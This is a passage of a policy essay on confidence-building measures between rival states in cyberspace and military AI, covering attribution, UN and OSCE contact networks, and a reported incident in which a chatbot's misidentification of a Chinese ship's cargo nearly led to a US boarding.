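Borghard and Lonergan apply Holst's four types of confidence-building measure to cyber operations. Information measures are the easiest to apply. Governments can share facts about criminal hackers, warn each other of weaknesses in software and publish their policies. More than 420 computer emergency response teams in over 80 countries already exchange technical warnings, which help everyone defend against criminals. But a government that discovers a flaw in widely used software may prefer to keep it secret so its own spies can use it.

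Advance notice and observers are much harder to arrange. A tank works just as well after a foreign officer has counted it, but a cyber weapon usually depends on a flaw that its target does not know about. If observers learned of the flaw, their governments would repair it. Developers also tailor the most sophisticated weapons to one target, so a demonstration could reveal the intended target. (The Stuxnet program, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, would not have worked on North Korean ones.) The host could practise with invented or publicly available tools instead, but then the observers would learn nothing about the host's real capabilities. Even a purely defensive exercise shows where the host's networks are weak.

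Borghard and Lonergan see modest uses for exercises. Allies can observe each other's exercises, as NATO members do, though allies are not the ones who need reassurance. A government could also announce that its cyber forces had successfully completed an offensive exercise, which might persuade a rival that the government has those forces under control.

Most cyber forces need no visible mobilisation, as *How to De-Escalate a Cyber Conflict* (2022) points out, so a government that wants to calm a crisis cannot show a rival that it has stood them down. During the Cuban missile crisis, by contrast, Soviet leaders knew that American forces were on high alert and could tell when the alert level came down.

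Cyberattacks are not a dependable warning of war either. Small Wars Journal (2026) compares their timing in three recent wars. Russia launched cyberattacks before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Hamas launched its first cyberattacks twelve minutes after its assault on Israel began in October 2023. Israel seems to have waited nearly a week after its air strikes on Iran in June 2025 before carrying out any major cyberattack.

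Crisis lines, one of Holst's stabilisation measures, carry over well to cyber operations because they don't reveal anyone's capabilities. Arms races are harder to slow, since anyone can buy or download many of the tools. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, tried to restrict trade in hacking technology. Security companies objected that they needed the same technology to find and repair flaws, and the United States never put some of the disputed provisions into effect. The greatest disagreement is over political stability.

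### Is foreign information a threat?

Many authoritarian governments see an open internet as a threat to their survival because citizens can use it to organise and to read material the government disapproves of. Most democracies consider open access desirable, and some call it a human right. Borghard and Lonergan point out that both kinds of government nevertheless use the internet to influence people in other countries. For about a decade, the United States spent roughly $2 million a year helping internet users in China and elsewhere reach blocked sites such as Voice of America. A Chinese official could call this subversion even if an American official called it support for free speech.

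Lewis, the rapporteur of a UN expert group on cybersecurity, argues in the 2011 paper *Confidence-building and international agreement in cybersecurity* that Russia and China are sincere in calling information a threat. Free access to information threatens their governments even when nobody is aiming it at them. They therefore prefer the term "information security" to "cybersecurity", and Putin's offer referred to the information space for the same reason. If Washington accepted that wording, it might be agreeing to treat foreign journalism as a kind of attack.

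The division has become less clear since Russia interfered in the 2016 American election. France's president called for a ban on fake news during election campaigns, and Germany began fining social media companies that failed to remove offensive content. Zabierek and colleagues, whose American and Russian members worked separately, agreed that both governments find disinformation highly problematic. But each government mainly wants the other to stop. An agreement would require both to give something up, and neither has shown much sign of wanting to.

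### Spying or preparing to attack

Lin (2012), in *Escalation Dynamics and Conflict Termination in Cyberspace*, compares a computer to a locked filing cabinet: someone who picks the lock can read the papers or destroy them. Spies and attackers get into a network in the same ways and exploit the same flaws. Only the "payload", or what the software does once inside, differs. If the intruder can send the software new instructions, a program that has been copying files may later delete them.

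Rules of the road work poorly for cyber operations because they govern conduct, and in cyberspace intent may be all that separates a forbidden attack from permitted spying, as Lin observed in a passage quoted by Borghard and Lonergan. A naval officer can film a gun as it turns, but a cyber intruder can change its purpose from spying to attack without doing anything the victim would notice.

An intruder cannot easily reassure its victim, even if it wants to, because admitting to the intrusion helps the victim remove it. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of how a crisis between the United States and China might escalate, explains that a promise not to use the intrusion for an attack offers little reassurance, because the intruder can change its mind. Serious attacks usually need months of preparation inside the target's network, and that preparation looks much like ordinary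 espionage. Some evidence suggests that the hackers who caused a blackout in Ukraine in 2015 first entered the network only to spy.

Sometimes an intrusion's purpose is clear from its target. In 2025 Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, found that a group linked to China had reached the systems that control physical processes at American utilities. Dragos's chief executive, Robert M. Lee, said that nothing the group took was useful as intellectual property and that everything it learned was "only useful for disrupting or causing destruction", according to SoylentNews. Lee may well be right, but knowing what the access is for does not reveal whether anyone intends to use it, because armed forces prepare for many wars that their governments never start.

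The value of spying also weakens the shared interest behind any agreement. Under the 1972 agreement, the navies could go on watching each other from a distance, but a spy has to break into a network to collect intelligence from it, and that intrusion itself alarms the victim. Lewis argues that promising never to use cyber tools first against a rival's networks would amount to promising not to spy. Zabierek and her American co-authors see "no scenario" in which Russia and the United States would ban cyber espionage altogether. In terms of the harassment model, spying brings a large benefit and has so far carried little risk of a clash, so rivals may prefer to keep spying on each other rather than agree to restraint.

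### Proxies and private networks

Finding out who is behind an intrusion is difficult but often possible. Lin distinguishes the clues that hackers leave in a network from the fuller picture that investigators can build by adding other intelligence. Even that fuller picture only supports a judgement that could be wrong, and it is less reliable if the hackers use new methods or the victim has to respond quickly.

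A government that has identified who was behind a cyber operation may still be unable to convince the accused government. A former American official told Zabierek and colleagues that Russia had sometimes asked for more evidence than the United States would provide, because the evidence would have exposed secret sources. A film of a destroyer's wake reveals very little by comparison. Russia also continued to deny involvement even after American prosecutors had charged its intelligence officers.

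Governments also rely on proxies, people outside the armed forces who act for the state. In 2017 American prosecutors charged officers of the FSB, a Russian intelligence agency, and two hackers who had allegedly helped them steal data from Yahoo. The theft reportedly served both espionage and ordinary crime. Other hackers act without orders. After the collision near Hainan in 2001, Chinese and American hackers attacked websites in each other's countries. Lin warns that a rival may not believe a government that says it is trying to restrain such hackers, and that a government can use them as cover for its own attacks. A third country could also imitate one rival to provoke the other.

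Borghard and Lonergan propose that states pledge to let only their armed forces conduct offensive cyber operations, on orders from political leaders. They expect governments to restrain proxies only if the risk of escalation comes to outweigh the benefit of deniability.

Private companies make such rules harder to apply on the victim's side, because they own and run most of the infrastructure and are the main targets. A navy commands its own ships and can decide when to complain about an incident, but a power company may find an intruder before the government does. Security firms often name a culprit publicly before governments do. The naval channel worked partly because officers could settle incidents quietly, which is harder when a company has already published its findings.

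### An intruder in the power grid

Suppose that aircraft from two rival countries, Northland and Southland, collide near a disputed island and a pilot dies. While the leaders argue over who was to blame, Northland's power companies check their systems more thoroughly than usual. One finds foreign software in the network that supplies electricity to the country's main naval base. The software has been there for at least eight months. It has been sending data abroad and can receive new instructions, but nothing has stopped working.

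Northland's government cannot tell:

- whether the software belongs to Southland, a criminal gang or a third country that would like to see the two fight;
- whether, if it came from Southland, the leaders there ordered it or even know about it;
- whether its purpose is to learn about the base or to cut off the power, and whether that has changed since the collision;
- how much damage it could do, and how quickly;
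- whether there is more of it elsewhere.

The timing of the discovery does not show that an attack was beginning, because the company found the software by looking harder. Lin expects people to search more closely during crises and find old intrusions when they are most inclined to see them as the start of an attack.

Northland could call Southland on a hotline, but Southland would deny everything whether or not it was guilty. If Southland admitted to spying and promised to go no further, Northland could not check whether it was telling the truth. Removing the software properly might take longer than the crisis lasts, and disconnecting the base from the grid could cause some of the disruption an attacker would want.

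Lin thinks no country can destroy another's ability to launch cyberattacks, so a cyberattack on Southland's hackers would not help Northland much. That removes one reason to strike first. But Northland's admirals might want to send the fleet to sea while the base still has power, and Southland's satellites would then show a navy leaving port in the middle of a crisis.

Even after a cyberattack, investigators can remain unsure who was responsible and what the attackers tried to do. In late December 2025 hackers attacked Poland's energy system. The security company Dragos linked them to a Russian state-sponsored group with medium confidence, according to The Hacker News' *Russian ELECTRUM Tied to December 2025 Cyber Attack on Polish Power Grid* (2026). Dragos found that the hackers had disrupted about 30 generation sites and ruined some equipment without causing a power cut, but it could not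 tell whether they had tried to operate the equipment or only to disable communications. ESET, another security company, also blamed Russian hackers with medium confidence but knew of no successful disruption, according to TechRadar's *Researchers say Russian government hackers were behind attempted Poland power outage*. Poland's government did not have to decide within hours whether to go to war over the attack, as a government might in a military crisis.

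### Do cyber operations escalate?

No state has yet gone to war over a discovery like Northland's. *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation* (Healey and Singh, 2025) divides experts into "doubters", who think states will not risk war even after serious cyber harm, and "worriers", who fear that cyber operations will cause more crises and wars.

Most of the evidence supports those who doubt that cyber operations cause escalation. Erica Lonergan writes for the Atlantic Council that war games, statistics, surveys and case studies offer little support for the idea. *The Cyber Escalation Fallacy* reports that rivals have been through hundreds of cyber incidents without one leading to war. North Korea carried out at least four major cyberattacks on South Korea, including one in 2013 that disrupted banks and broadcasters. In surveys, Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack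 than for a physical attack with the same effects.

In *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, Borghard and Lonergan argue that cyber weapons are poor tools for retaliation because a government may not have a suitable one ready when it needs it and cannot be sure what effect the weapon would have. A government that cannot reliably retaliate in kind may decide not to respond.

This evidence is good for ordinary times, but it covers few situations like Northland's. When *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* appeared in 2020, the United States and China had not had a military crisis since they began developing these capabilities in the mid-2000s, and much of the research relied on American participants. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) offers a way to reconcile the two camps. Cyber operations may give states an outlet that physically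 harms nobody in calm periods, but may tempt leaders to act early in an acute crisis because they work best as a surprise.

The 2026 war between the United States and Iran does not settle the question, because the war led to the cyberattacks. Attacks on American infrastructure increased significantly, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using "evolved" capabilities in AI-generated malware*. In July 2026, hackers with apparent links to Iran attacked 30 community water systems in Minnesota. By December, Iran-linked hackers were targeting industrial control systems in the United States and Britain, according to The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign Targeting U.S. and U.K. Water and Energy Systems* (2026).

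If the doubters are right, governments have less reason to want rules, because they lose little from a cyber clash. But a paper from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, describes cyberspace as a world of spies until recently, and warns that policies allowing pre-emptive operations could cause inadvertent escalation between great powers. If so, the reassuring record may not last, because it comes from a period when governments were more cautious than they may be in future.

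### Nuclear command and critical infrastructure

Interests overlap most clearly on the systems that control nuclear weapons. A government that found an intruder there might fear losing its ability to retaliate, and the intruder's government would be in danger too. In Zabierek and colleagues' paper, the American and Russian contributors both suggested that the two countries consider barring cyber operations against such systems.

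Klimburg would borrow the "special caution areas" of the 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities and forbid every kind of cyber activity inside them, including spying. The advantage over most proposals is that the victim would not have to work out what an intruder intended, because all intrusions would be forbidden.

A state that detected an intrusion would still have to work out who was responsible, and intelligence services would have to give up a valuable target. The two sides would also need to agree on what the special caution area covers. Some American analysts say that certain nuclear powers have deliberately mixed their nuclear and conventional command systems to protect both. Klimburg replies that a special caution area exists only if all parties accept it, so no state could shield its ordinary forces by declaring them nuclear. But a rival might reject the whole area because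 it wants to be able to reach the conventional systems inside it. Pavel Sharikov, the Russian contributor to Zabierek and colleagues, says Moscow's official position that it does not use cyber tools offensively is another obstacle. As long as Russia maintains that position, negotiators cannot easily separate nuclear dangers from everyday disputes about hacking.

Both sides also want to keep hostile software out of their power grids and water systems, and the American contributors put a ban on certain attacks on critical infrastructure at the top of their list. Recent conduct suggests that this interest is weaker than it sounds. In August 2026 American authorities disrupted a China-backed campaign that had for years used hijacked internet-connected devices against power companies and the Department of Energy (Jones, 2026, *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting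 US critical infrastructure*). In October researchers found that Volt Typhoon, which the United States accuses of preparing destructive attacks on its infrastructure, had built another hacking network after an earlier crackdown (DiMolfetta, 2026, *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*). A government may fear a blackout at home and still want to be able to cause one at a rival's naval base during a war.

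Rivals' interests overlap more on software that does something its owner did not order, or that stays active after the fighting stops. Lin compares the second problem to clearing mines. States that wanted a ceasefire would need to know where they had planted their software and be able to disable it, which may rule out programs that act entirely on their own. A government could prepare for this alone and in secret, but its rival would then get no reassurance until the two were already negotiating an end to a conflict.

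## Cyber confidence-building measures in practice

Despite these obstacles, the UN and several regional organisations have adopted more than 40 cyber CBMs since 2013, in addition to agreements between pairs of governments. Most concern whom to call after an incident or which policies to publish, and hardly any restrict what a state's hackers may do.

### The US-Russian channels of 2013

In June 2013 Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin announced three channels for cyber incidents, in a joint statement published by The American Presidency Project. Their officials had been discussing the subject for two years, according to The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security*. Arms Control Law's *Call Me, Maybe* (2013) and the Atlantic Council give the details:

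- The two countries' computer emergency response teams would exchange technical information about malicious software that seemed to come from the other's territory.
- The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which already handled missile notices, would carry urgent messages and "formal inquiries" about incidents of national concern.
- The US Cybersecurity Coordinator and the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council would have a secure voice line for managing a crisis.

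These channels suit more and less serious complaints. An American technician could ask a Russian counterpart about a suspicious server without accusing the Russian government, while a call between the two senior officials would signal that the US government considered the matter dangerous.

A joint working group discussed how to carry out the measures and, according to the White House, agreed to meet regularly. Pleil (2025) writes in *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* that the two countries' cyber agreements ended when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014. Only the routine cooperation can have ended then, because the Obama administration used the link between the centres in 2016.

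On 31 October 2016, eight days before the presidential election, the United States sent Russia a warning about its interference through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres. The 2013 arrangement provided for inquiries, which invite an explanation, but Washington had publicly blamed Russia about three weeks earlier and so was not asking for one.

It is unclear whether the warning had any effect. It came too late to stop hackers from Russian military intelligence from copying emails from two Democratic Party committees and publishing many of them. American officials later found no sign that anyone had altered votes. The warning may have deterred Russia from going further, or Russia may never have planned to tamper with the count. The episode does show that the link still worked when relations were bad.

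### The US-China accord of 2015

In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to benefit its own companies. They also promised to respond promptly to each other's requests for information and assistance concerning malicious cyber activity. The accord did not cover spying on governments and armed forces, so both countries could continue the espionage they valued most.

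Few other cyber agreements have required a major power to stop something it was doing. The burden fell mostly on China, because the United States maintained that it did not steal secrets for its companies. China probably agreed mainly to avoid the sanctions that the Obama administration had been preparing before Xi's visit. If so, the accord depended more on an American threat than on a shared fear of a clash.

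The evidence on whether China complied is mixed. In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported a marked fall in successful intrusions by Chinese groups, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the accord. FireEye also credited Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and the publicity the United States had given to Chinese hacking. Some hackers may have become harder to detect. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China was violating the agreement. A month later American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers who had allegedly stolen business secrets while working with China's Ministry of State Security.

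The accord may have prolonged a decline that had other causes. By 2018 the two governments were in a trade war, and the threat of sanctions was much weaker because the United States was already imposing tariffs. The Incidents at Sea Agreement survived a similar worsening of relations, but both navies had their own reasons to want it.

### The OSCE's sixteen measures

The OSCE's cyber CBMs are a good test of whether rivals use the measures they agree to, because its 57 participating states include the United States, Russia and Ukraine. The states agreed on eleven measures in 2013 and five more in 2016, all voluntary. In 2017 they decided to add no more for the time being and to concentrate on carrying out the existing ones. Since 2018, individual governments have been able to "adopt" a measure, which means taking responsibility for working out how to apply it. Pleil identified 26 adopters,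 covering 11 of the 16 measures.

The network of contact points is the clearest success. About 60% of the states had nominated a contact in 2015, and all but one have now done so. Most name a technician from a response team and an official from the foreign ministry. The OSCE's secretariat tests the network twice a year. Contacts may have to confirm their details within 24 hours, or respond within 48 hours to an invented cross-border incident. They can use nine standard templates, for example to report an incident, ask for information or express concern.

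The third measure on the list comes closest to crisis management. A government that suspects another of a cyberattack can ask for consultations to check its suspicion before accusing anyone in public. Germany and Switzerland led the work on a procedure, and states rehearsed it in 2024 and 2025. According to Pleil, no state has yet used it in a real case.

Pleil nevertheless rates this measure as widely implemented, because states have practised it. By the same standard, 11 of the 16 measures are widely implemented, four are less widely implemented, and one has too little data to judge. The ratings cover states' actions, not their effects, and include actions that states took for other reasons. The measure on cybercrime laws scores well partly because 85% of OSCE states have signed or ratified the Budapest Convention, which took effect nine years before the OSCE adopted the measure. Pleil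 acknowledges that states did not pass such laws to build confidence.

Other measures achieved less than intended. The OSCE states had hoped to agree on a common glossary so that officials would not misunderstand each other in a crisis. In 2020 a team of students collected more than 1,800 terms that governments had used in 225 documents. The glossary has since grown to over 2,000 terms, but the states have given up on common definitions because they proved too political.

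The secretariat does not record how often states use the contact network, but a few have described using it. Kazakhstan asked another state for information during an incident. The Czech Republic warned other states about attacks on hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic. Citing the rise in tension, Germany has reported major incidents through the network since May 2022, including a 2023 attack on a company that runs computer systems for local councils. The Kazakh request is closer to the network's purpose than the Czech and German messages, which were useful warnings but did not put a question to a suspected attacker.

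### From expert groups to a permanent UN body

At first, small groups of government experts handled the subject at the UN. The first group met in 2004 and could not agree on a report. Later groups concluded in 2013 that international law applies to cyberspace and in 2015 proposed eleven voluntary norms of behaviour. They also recommended CBMs, including national contact points.

The 2016–17 group failed to produce a report because its members could not agree on how international law applies to sovereignty, self-defence and countermeasures, and some thought it too early to address these questions. Borghard and Lonergan consider this a step backwards because the talks reopened the question of whether international law applied at all. They add that expectations had been unrealistically high, since governments always find it hard to agree on how to interpret international law. The report required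 consensus, so the legal dispute also prevented progress on CBMs, even though they were not the main point of disagreement.

In 2019 the UN opened the talks to all its members through a working group. A second group, which finished in July 2025, agreed on eight CBMs. Pleil finds that states have made substantial progress on only one, a global directory of contact points. The others, which include exchanging views, sharing national strategies and holding seminars, are so general that states partly fulfil them just by attending UN meetings.

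The directory launched in May 2024, eleven years after the experts first recommended it. An official who wants to ask about an incident uses it to find the right contact in the other country, then describes what happened and asks for information. The contact either answers or estimates when an answer will come. The two governments then choose their own channel for anything sensitive.

By mid-2025 about 120 states had joined, with roughly 300 contacts between them. In two tests in 2024, the UN asked every contact to confirm receipt of a message within 48 hours, and 60% to 70% replied. If 70% of the 120 states replied today, the UN would reach 84 states, fewer than half of its 193 members. The number may be higher, because many states have more than one contact and only one needs to answer.

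A working directory can also burden the states that use it. In December 2024 France warned other states not to overuse it. Two months later Germany, speaking for both countries, complained that identical requests kept arriving after the recipients had explained how to pursue the matter. Germany said the aim seemed to be "spamming our cybersecurity agencies". A state that repeats an accusation through the directory can waste its rival's time while creating a record of apparent cooperation.

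The working group's final report also established the Global Mechanism, the first permanent UN body on cyber security (Meyer, *Global Cyber Security*, 2026). It has had a slow start. At its first meeting, on 30 March 2026, members elected Egriselda López of El Salvador as chair. Russia did not oppose López but objected to the procedure (Digital Watch, *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*, 2026). The opening session ended without agreement on the agenda or on who would help to lead the discussions (Digital Watch, *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*). In April, Global Partners Digital (2026) warned that progress would suffer if members treated the consensus rule as a requirement for unanimity.

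The UN Global Mechanism held its first full session in July. The European Union wanted states to start by carrying out existing CBMs, according to CADE's *EU outlines priorities for confidence-building measures at UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity*. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia pressed for legally binding agreements and changes to the directory. Most members of the previous working group had also wanted to carry out existing measures before adding new ones. Western governments had opposed an Iranian proposal for a CBM guaranteeing access to technology markets, which critics saw as a way around sanctions. The Mechanism's thematic groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

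### Contact points in other regions

Regional organisations have put most of their effort into contact points too. The table uses Pleil's figures, which run to 2025.

| Organisation | Contact points | Tests | Use in real incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSCE (57 states) | All but one state | Twice a year, with a good response | Some warnings and requests, but no formal consultations |
| Organization of American States (35) | 84 officials, from nearly all states | Regular, with a consistently high response | Exchanges during a ransomware campaign in 2022 |
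| ASEAN Regional Forum (27 members) | 20 states in 2024 | Periodic | No recorded use of its consultation procedure |
| Economic Community of West African States (12) | All states | First test planned for late 2025 | None reported |
| UN (193) | About 120 states | Twice a year, with a 60–70% response | Complaints about repeated requests |

The ASEAN Regional Forum matters most for relations between major powers, because its members include the United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Under its consultation procedure, a state that suffers an attack on critical infrastructure and suspects another member can notify that member without blaming it. That member should acknowledge the message, ideally within 48 hours, and the two can then hold talks, with a mediator if they want one. In practice, the forum mostly holds one or two workshops a year, and political disputes have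 blocked many of them.

The states of the Americas have been more active, perhaps because fewer of them are serious rivals. Under their rules, a government should not treat a call about an incident as an accusation, since attacks often pass through computers in uninvolved countries. They have also trained more than 850 officials since 2017. The training may also help other countries, because a government that cannot investigate its own networks cannot give a useful answer about an attack that seems to come from those networks.

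### Why contact points spread and restraint does not

In 2018, Borghard and Lonergan sorted the OSCE and UN measures by Holst's types. They found many measures for sharing information and handling crises, but none for advance notice or observation. They found only some information exchanges that addressed arms races, and nothing that addressed political stability. The UN, American and West African measures adopted since then follow the same pattern.

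States adopt the measures that require them to give up the least. A contact point reveals little more than a name and phone number, and the official who answers can decide how much to say. Governments also control what goes into a policy paper, and the OSCE measure on national strategies leaves "the extent to be determined by the providing parties". Advance notice, observers and restraint would require states to reveal secrets or lose access to rivals' networks.

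In organisations that work by consensus, any member can block a demanding confidence-building measure, so negotiators look for wording that every member will accept. Pleil finds that they have tended to leave the details of implementation for later.

Governments have accepted some restraint elsewhere, in the UN's eleven norms and the US-China accord. Neither included anything like the annual naval reviews, where officers had to explain what a particular ship had done on a particular day. The OSCE's cyber group meets four times a year, more often than the navies did, but its delegates mostly report on their own country's progress. They have a communication channel but no agreed rules of conduct whose breaches they could discuss.

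### Useful minimum or empty activity?

Pleil argues that these measures keep states talking when little else does. The OSCE's cyber work continued after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, while the Vienna Document largely stopped working. A channel may still be useful even if it goes unused for long periods. American and Soviet leaders first used their hotline in a crisis four years after they agreed to set it up, and they were glad to have it.

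Sceptics can argue that rivals have hardly used the cyber channels for their main purpose. No state invoked the OSCE's four-year-old measure on consultations when the NotPetya program spread from Ukraine in 2017. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Western governments regard NotPetya as a deliberate Russian attack, and the OSCE states had not yet worked out how consultations would run. Sceptics can also object that organisers count workshops, training courses and published strategies as progress, though a government can take part in all of them while its hackers prepare to attack another member's power grid.

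The favourable view is more convincing for contact networks than for the other measures. A list of contacts who reliably respond could help in a crisis and costs very little. Seminars and strategies may improve a country's defences, but there is little evidence that they change what rivals believe about each other's intentions.

Better evidence would come from records of requests between rivals, including how quickly the other side answered and whether the answer changed anyone's decision. Simon and Simon could judge the Moscow-Washington hotline because they could read the messages. Bilateral exchanges over cyber channels are usually confidential, and the UN's disarmament office has no mandate to track whether states carry out the CBMs. Researchers could still examine serious incidents in which one member suspected another and check whether the victim used the contact network, called an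 embassy or went straight to the press. The network adds little if governments regularly bypass it even when they want an explanation.

The tests could also be more demanding. The OSCE's secretariat and the UN now send the test messages, and a contact has no reason to ignore them. The tests would reveal more if rivals sent them to each other without warning during a period of tension and compared the responses with those from a quiet month. But one documented case of a government holding back from retaliation because of an answer it received would be more persuasive than any response rate.

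## Where interests in military AI overlap and where they clash

Rivals have given up very little in cyberspace, partly because spying on each other's networks is useful and has rarely led to anything worse. Military AI looks more promising at first. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the United States and China may both want to win the AI race, but neither wants AI to set off an accidental war, least of all a nuclear one. In a 2021 position paper, the Chinese government named strategic miscalculation and conflict escalation among the risks of military AI.

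Both governments also expect AI to make them much stronger. President Donald Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan aims at the "commanding heights" of science and technology. Whether fear or ambition has more influence depends on what the software is for. The four conditions apply differently to software that warns of a nuclear attack, software that picks targets and software that defends a network without human input.

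### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, an American intelligence report identified the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military prepared to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials re-examined the evidence and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN that September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

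An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked the chatbot about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and came to the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn that conclusion into a standard intelligence report, so it probably looked like any other report when it reached the people planning the operation.

Everything known about the episode comes from CNN's anonymous sources. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* reports that four of them said the military moved to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Neither the Pentagon nor the special operations command in the Pacific, where the underlying intelligence originated, answered CNN's questions. CNN could not find out which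 chatbot the analyst had used or what the ship was really carrying.

The evidence for the operation is therefore fairly good, but the danger of war is harder to judge. The claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from a single source, and China might have responded to a boarding with only a protest. Some retellings went well beyond CNN's account. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* described the possible war as World War III, and TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* described the supposed cargo as "nuclear arms".

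The conditions that led to the mistake are common. More than 1.3 million people in the American defence department had used its AI platform, GenAI.mil, within about five months, according to TechRadar. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that analysts and officials told CNN that no single set of guidelines covers their use of such tools. Some said that AI had increased the pressure to share information quickly, and one source said that "hallucinations", false statements that a model presents as fact, had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence agencies.

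A boarding would have combined accidental and inadvertent escalation. The chatbot's answer was an error, but the sailors would have boarded on orders, and Chinese commanders could have taken the boarding for the start of a campaign against their shipping. Calling Beijing first might have resolved the confusion, but the Americans had a reason not to, because the call might have revealed that they were intercepting communications about the ship. After a boarding, they would have had to persuade China that it resulted from a chatbot's mistake. China might not have believed them, just as some Pakistani leaders still do not believe India's similar explanation for the missile it fired in 2022.

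### Warning of a nuclear attack

Interests overlap most over nuclear warning, because both sides could lose almost everything in a war started by a false alarm. Michael Horowitz reviews the arguments in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, and admits there is hardly any evidence yet on how armed forces will use AI in their nuclear systems.

An algorithm could examine satellite and radar data and report patterns that look like a missile launch, but it would have to be extraordinarily accurate. Suppose it checks its sensors once a minute and wrongly reports an attack only once in a million checks. A year has about 526,000 minutes, so it would raise a false alarm roughly every two years. If real attacks came once a century, false alarms would outnumber real ones by more than fifty to one, and an officer who received an alarm should assume it was false.

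The designers would also struggle to show that the error rate was one in a million. There are no records of past nuclear attacks to train an algorithm on, so they would have to use simulated data, and the algorithm might fail in a situation that nobody had thought to simulate. An adversary or a third party might also feed it false signals.

Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983 not to trust his computer is the standard example in arguments for keeping a person in charge. But a person working with a machine that is nearly always right may stop questioning it, a tendency known as automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people given a very reliable but imperfect automated aid for a monitoring task did worse than people without one. Those with the aid missed events it did not flag, and they followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other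 instruments that were completely reliable. In 2003, misplaced confidence in the American Patriot missile system's ability to tell friend from foe contributed to friendly-fire deaths.

Horowitz expects automation bias to be worst early on, when people trust a technology more than it deserves. Accidents may then make them trust it too little, even as it improves, until they have enough experience to judge it accurately. Too little trust also has drawbacks. If an algorithm recognised a launch sooner than a human team, a president would have more time to decide and might discover in that time that the warning was false.

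Countries have an interest in their rivals' warning systems working well, which is true of few other military capabilities. The United States would be safer if Russia's system worked better, because a Russian president with ten minutes to think is less dangerous than one with five. But each side has good reason to keep its own system secret, since someone who knows exactly what sets off an alarm can try to trigger a false one or launch an attack that the system won't detect.

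A promise to keep people in control of nuclear weapons is almost impossible for outsiders to check. Satellites can photograph a radar station, but they can't show whether the officer inside reads the screen carefully or approves whatever appears on it. Governments have found it relatively easy to disavow algorithms that launch missiles by themselves, though Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that they have not formally committed to renouncing them. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the American defence department undertook to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out.

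The lack of verification may not matter much for a government that is confident in its arsenal. In the model of harassment at sea, a navy holds back even without an agreement if it risks more from harassment than it gains. A leader who has plenty of nuclear weapons and wants to keep personal control of them is in much the same position. That makes a promise to keep such control believable, but the promise changes little.

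### States that doubt they could retaliate

Other governments may have more to gain from automation. Horowitz argues that a state's willingness to take risks with AI depends largely on its confidence in its second-strike forces, the weapons it could still use to retaliate after an enemy's first attack. A state that trusts its submarines to survive can wait to see whether an alarm is real, but one that fears an attack could destroy its missiles and kill its leaders within minutes may accept a higher risk of accidents to respond faster.

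The Soviet Union's Perimeter system was a product of that fear, although experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviets ever fully deployed it. In most accounts, if the system detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order.

Recent behaviour fits Horowitz's argument reasonably well. American officials have sounded unenthusiastic about AI in core nuclear tasks. When the US Air Force was developing its B-21 bomber, the general in charge of its nuclear forces said, "I like the man in the loop." Russia, whose conventional forces are weaker than America's, has shown more interest in nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might also be tempted by automation.

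But he offers another explanation for some of these cases. Autocrats often fear that their soldiers secretly oppose the regime and will refuse orders, and an algorithm cannot refuse an order for that reason. Russia and North Korea are both autocracies that might doubt their ability to retaliate, so their behaviour fits either explanation. The difference matters for diplomacy because reassurance from Washington might calm a government that fears an American attack, but it would not help with one that distrusts its own soldiers.

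On either explanation, the governments most likely to automate nuclear decisions are the least likely to sign an agreement against it. Horowitz's argument has another implication, which he mentions only in a note. Larger arsenals may reduce the temptation to automate if they make states more confident that they could retaliate. So someone who wants China to have both fewer warheads and less automation may have to choose between them.

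AI could also weaken that confidence directly. Drones and algorithms might track the trucks that carry mobile missiles, and sensors in narrow straits might detect passing submarines. Horowitz doubts that this would soon make a first strike practical. An attacker would have to find all the trucks at once and hit them before they moved, and underwater drones have limited power and communicate poorly. The attacker would also have to trust these systems to work against an enemy that was trying to hide.

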